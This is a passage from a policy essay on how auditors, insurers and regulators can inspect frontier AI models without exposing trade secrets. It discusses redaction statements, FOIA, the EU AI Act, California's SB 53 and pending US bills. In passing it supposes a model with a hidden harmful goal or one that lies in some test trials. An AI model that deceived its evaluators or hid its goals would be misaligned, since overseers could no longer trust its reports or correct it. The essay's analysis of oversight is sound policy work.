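As the second incident shows, sorting information by sensitivity protects a file only if someone puts it in the right place. Embedded evaluation can reduce this risk. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices, so fewer secrets need to reach Transluce's computers. But OpenAI then controls the machines that hold the auditor's work, and the news publishers suing OpenAI complained of losing their searches on a machine it controlled.

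### What redaction statements can tell readers

METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where the text says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets, and it gives companies a reason not to cut essential evidence, because readers would learn that something important was missing.

However, METR decides what counts as important, and it acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without triggering a warning. Many small cuts can matter together, so an auditor should judge them as a group. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the developer cuts ten independent pieces of evidence from the report, each of which would multiply the odds by 1.2. One piece alone would raise the chance to only about 6%, but all ten would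 multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the chance to about 25%.

It also helps if the auditor says whether the evidence withheld from the public is favorable to the company. The auditor could write, for example, that this evidence had lowered its confidence in the company's monitoring. The insurer could act on that statement without seeing the evidence.

A redaction statement is least useful when the redacted information is nearly the same as the finding. METR had this problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they contained.

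Apollo's terms with OpenAI are more specific, as Mowshowitz quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Explaining the effect on readers matters because a cut can remove the only evidence they could have checked, even if Apollo's conclusions stay the same.

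Someone other than the auditor and the developer's managers should compare the redacted report with the original. Transluce's terms give the board committee an unredacted copy, so its members can see whether OpenAI has removed bad news by claiming it was confidential. But the committee oversees the company under audit and may have its own reasons to avoid a scandal. An insurer could require, as a condition of coverage, that its own expert read the full report at the developer's offices and say only whether the published version was fair.

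## Can governments compel access without exposing the secrets?

OpenAI chose which auditors to let into its offices, and it decides what else they may see. A law could take those decisions away from developers. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate to require independent audits. The groups argued that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

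Compelling access matters most for companies that would otherwise refuse, which probably include those with the most to hide. An auditor backed by law can also publish an unwelcome finding without losing access, and a developer that lies to it may face a fine. But the secrets can still leak from the public body that receives them, and anyone can request that body's records.

### A file that only the regulator reads

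US drug regulation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that makes a pill may buy the active ingredient from a supplier that won't tell customers how it is made. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know before it can approve the pill. The supplier therefore describes its process to the FDA alone, in a drug master file:

1. The supplier sends the FDA a letter of authorisation naming a customer who may rely on the file, and gives the customer a copy.
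2. The customer applies for approval of its pill and includes the letter in place of the missing details.
3. The FDA reads the file while reviewing the application. It does not approve the file separately.
4. If it finds a fault, it gives the details to the supplier and tells the customer only the general subject.
5. If the supplier later changes its process, it has to notify every customer that relies on the file.

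The customer learns the verdict without seeing the recipe, and one file can support many applications. The supplier isn't legally required to file, but its customers may be unable to sell their pills if it doesn't.

An AI developer could similarly file its training records and test results with a regulator. A company building a diagnostic tool on the model would refer to the file when it applied for approval, and would hear about any later change to the model. The arrangement works for drugs because the FDA knows which impurities to look for and how much of each is safe. A regulator checking a model for a hidden harmful goal would have no such list, so the insurer would rely on officials' judgment instead of an auditor's.

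### When the government gives a secret away

Pesticide makers have to send safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a product. Monsanto said its data had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. It sued because the law let the EPA use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Whether Monsanto could claim payment depended on what the law had promised when it submitted the data:

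| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure require compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only limited protection, on terms set out in advance | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and wanted permission to sell |

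Lawmakers can therefore reduce the risk of paying compensation by stating, before developers submit anything, which facts a regulator may publish. They may still have to offer developers something in return. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. The lead opinion did not accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes was a benefit comparable to a pesticide registration.

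This kind of compensation also covers only what the government chooses to do. If hackers stole a training recipe from a regulator, the developer would probably have no such claim.

### What the public can request

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government.

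Companies used to have to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer could probably meet this test for an embarrassing result, such as its model lying in 3% of trials, even if that figure was not useful enough to competitors to be a trade secret.

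The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. A separate criminal law prohibits officials from disclosing trade secrets without authority, and an official who does so can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. Agencies normally warn a company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop the release.

Whether Exemption 4 applies also depends on who runs the tests. It can cover a private auditor's report that a developer passes to an agency, because the report comes from outside the government. It fits the results of the government's own tests less well, because the government produced them. Agencies also can't use the law's exemptions to withhold information from Congress.

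### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if this information doesn't settle whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

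A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Early deletion limits the damage a hacker can do, but it could leave nothing to check if someone later challenged the verdict.

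EU law also lets people request the Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. Exemption 4 in the US has no such test, so requesters there can't argue that a model's dangers justify overriding the company's commercial interests.

The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and there appears to be no public record of it using Article 92. Most outside testing in Europe therefore still depends on the voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign when it came out in July 2025.

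Signatories to the code are expected to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. To qualify, evaluators need expertise and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

Charnock and colleagues explain that the "appropriate" access evaluators should get may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Best practice is a weak standard if it means whatever most developers do. If all developers gave auditors a week with a customer's account, a developer could argue that this was best practice.

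### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also say what part outside evaluators played, but the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators or to give the state access to a model.

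Developers have to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public gets only an annual summary with the details anonymised.

In California, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions. METR negotiated a similar right to tell readers about cuts, but California requires every large developer to tell them.

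Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Washington's unpublished framework

The federal government reviews unreleased models under rules that the public has not seen. According to a court declaration filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework in which a classified benchmark identifies "covered frontier models" and federal agencies review them before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that participation is officially voluntary and gives the government access up to 30 days before release.

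Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office criticizes an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" that it says makes Chinese models more attractive to customers. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

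Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that "the value of these records is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through review. The answer came on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post, lists what it held back:

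| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | The privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential commercial information |

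The government cited commercial secrecy only for the messages, because they drew on developers' customer lists. It did not claim that publishing the framework would expose any developer's trade secrets.

A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies already understand what the framework requires. But an insurer doesn't know what a model has to do to pass, so it can't tell how much a successful review is worth.

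### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and each would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would see the developers' secrets:

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
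| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and testing comes before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give outsiders the deepest access of the three. It covers internal use, which Apollo considers especially dangerous. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce keeps internal use out of published results. The act is also the only one with support from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

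*FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises the July version of the bill, which its sponsor has since revised. That version required an annual independent audit of whether a developer was complying with its own safety framework. The developer would publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials and to state attorneys general who had opted in. The summary could be read to mean that officials would get only the redacted version, which would tell them no more than it tells the public. A final law should state that they receive the full text.

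The White House is also pressing frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors themselves. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December. A developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one.

### Would a public body leak?

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to an early version of the FRONTIER Act because its audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also quotes a reply from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who thinks going without the audits is the greater risk. He may be right, but the audits could still expose trade secrets.

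Secrets that companies are forced to give a government can be stolen from it. In 2016, hackers broke into the system through which US companies must file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission and read unpublished earnings reports. The commission later accused traders of making at least $4.1 million by acting on those reports. The weights of a leading AI model would be worth far more and could attract foreign intelligence services as well as criminals.

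A regulator can reduce this risk by inspecting a model without keeping a copy. The AI Act lets the Commission test through an API, and the SAFE AI Act would send evaluators to the developer's offices, much as Britain had Huawei's equipment inspected at a centre the company owned. A breach at the regulator would then expose reports and notes but not the weights. The evaluators would still remember what they saw, so they might need cooling-off periods, as private auditors do.

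### Who controls the testing centre?

The main US body for testing frontier models is the recently renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

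Two former officials said the US AI testing agency's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier report in The Information, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), said three senior officials would move there. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no evidence so far that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders could hardly tell while the centre publishes nothing.

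The centre needs the money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July FRONTIER Act would have given its regulator a long list of duties, including licensing auditors and receiving confidential incident reports.

Private auditors could do some of this work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues for licensing them because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and the science has to develop quickly. But their independence is also in dispute. Curi reports that a lead investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from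 frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. A politician who wanted to hide one bad result would then have to influence a private auditor and its supervisor as well as a government office. A government could still weaken the standards for everyone, but that would be harder to do unnoticed.

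### Secrecy that suits both sides

A government that has approved a model may be as reluctant as the developer to let the public learn about the model's faults. Confidentiality rules written to protect trade secrets can then protect officials from criticism. Allen (2026) warns in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials could use an unpublished process to favour some companies and punish others. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have urged the White House to publish its AI framework.

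The government has good reason to keep secret its test questions and any details of a model's weaknesses that could help attackers. That doesn't explain why the public can't know which agency makes the decision, how long a review lasts, or how a developer can appeal. The government could publish those rules and, after each release, state which version it tested, how much access it had, and what it concluded. The insurer could then compare a government review with a private audit.

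Legislators could check the rest in confidence. Byrne's committee in Britain has asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment on those terms, and a US committee could ask for both the framework and the test results. Its members could then see whether a redaction protected a training method or hid an official's mistake, although each additional reader could also leak the secret.
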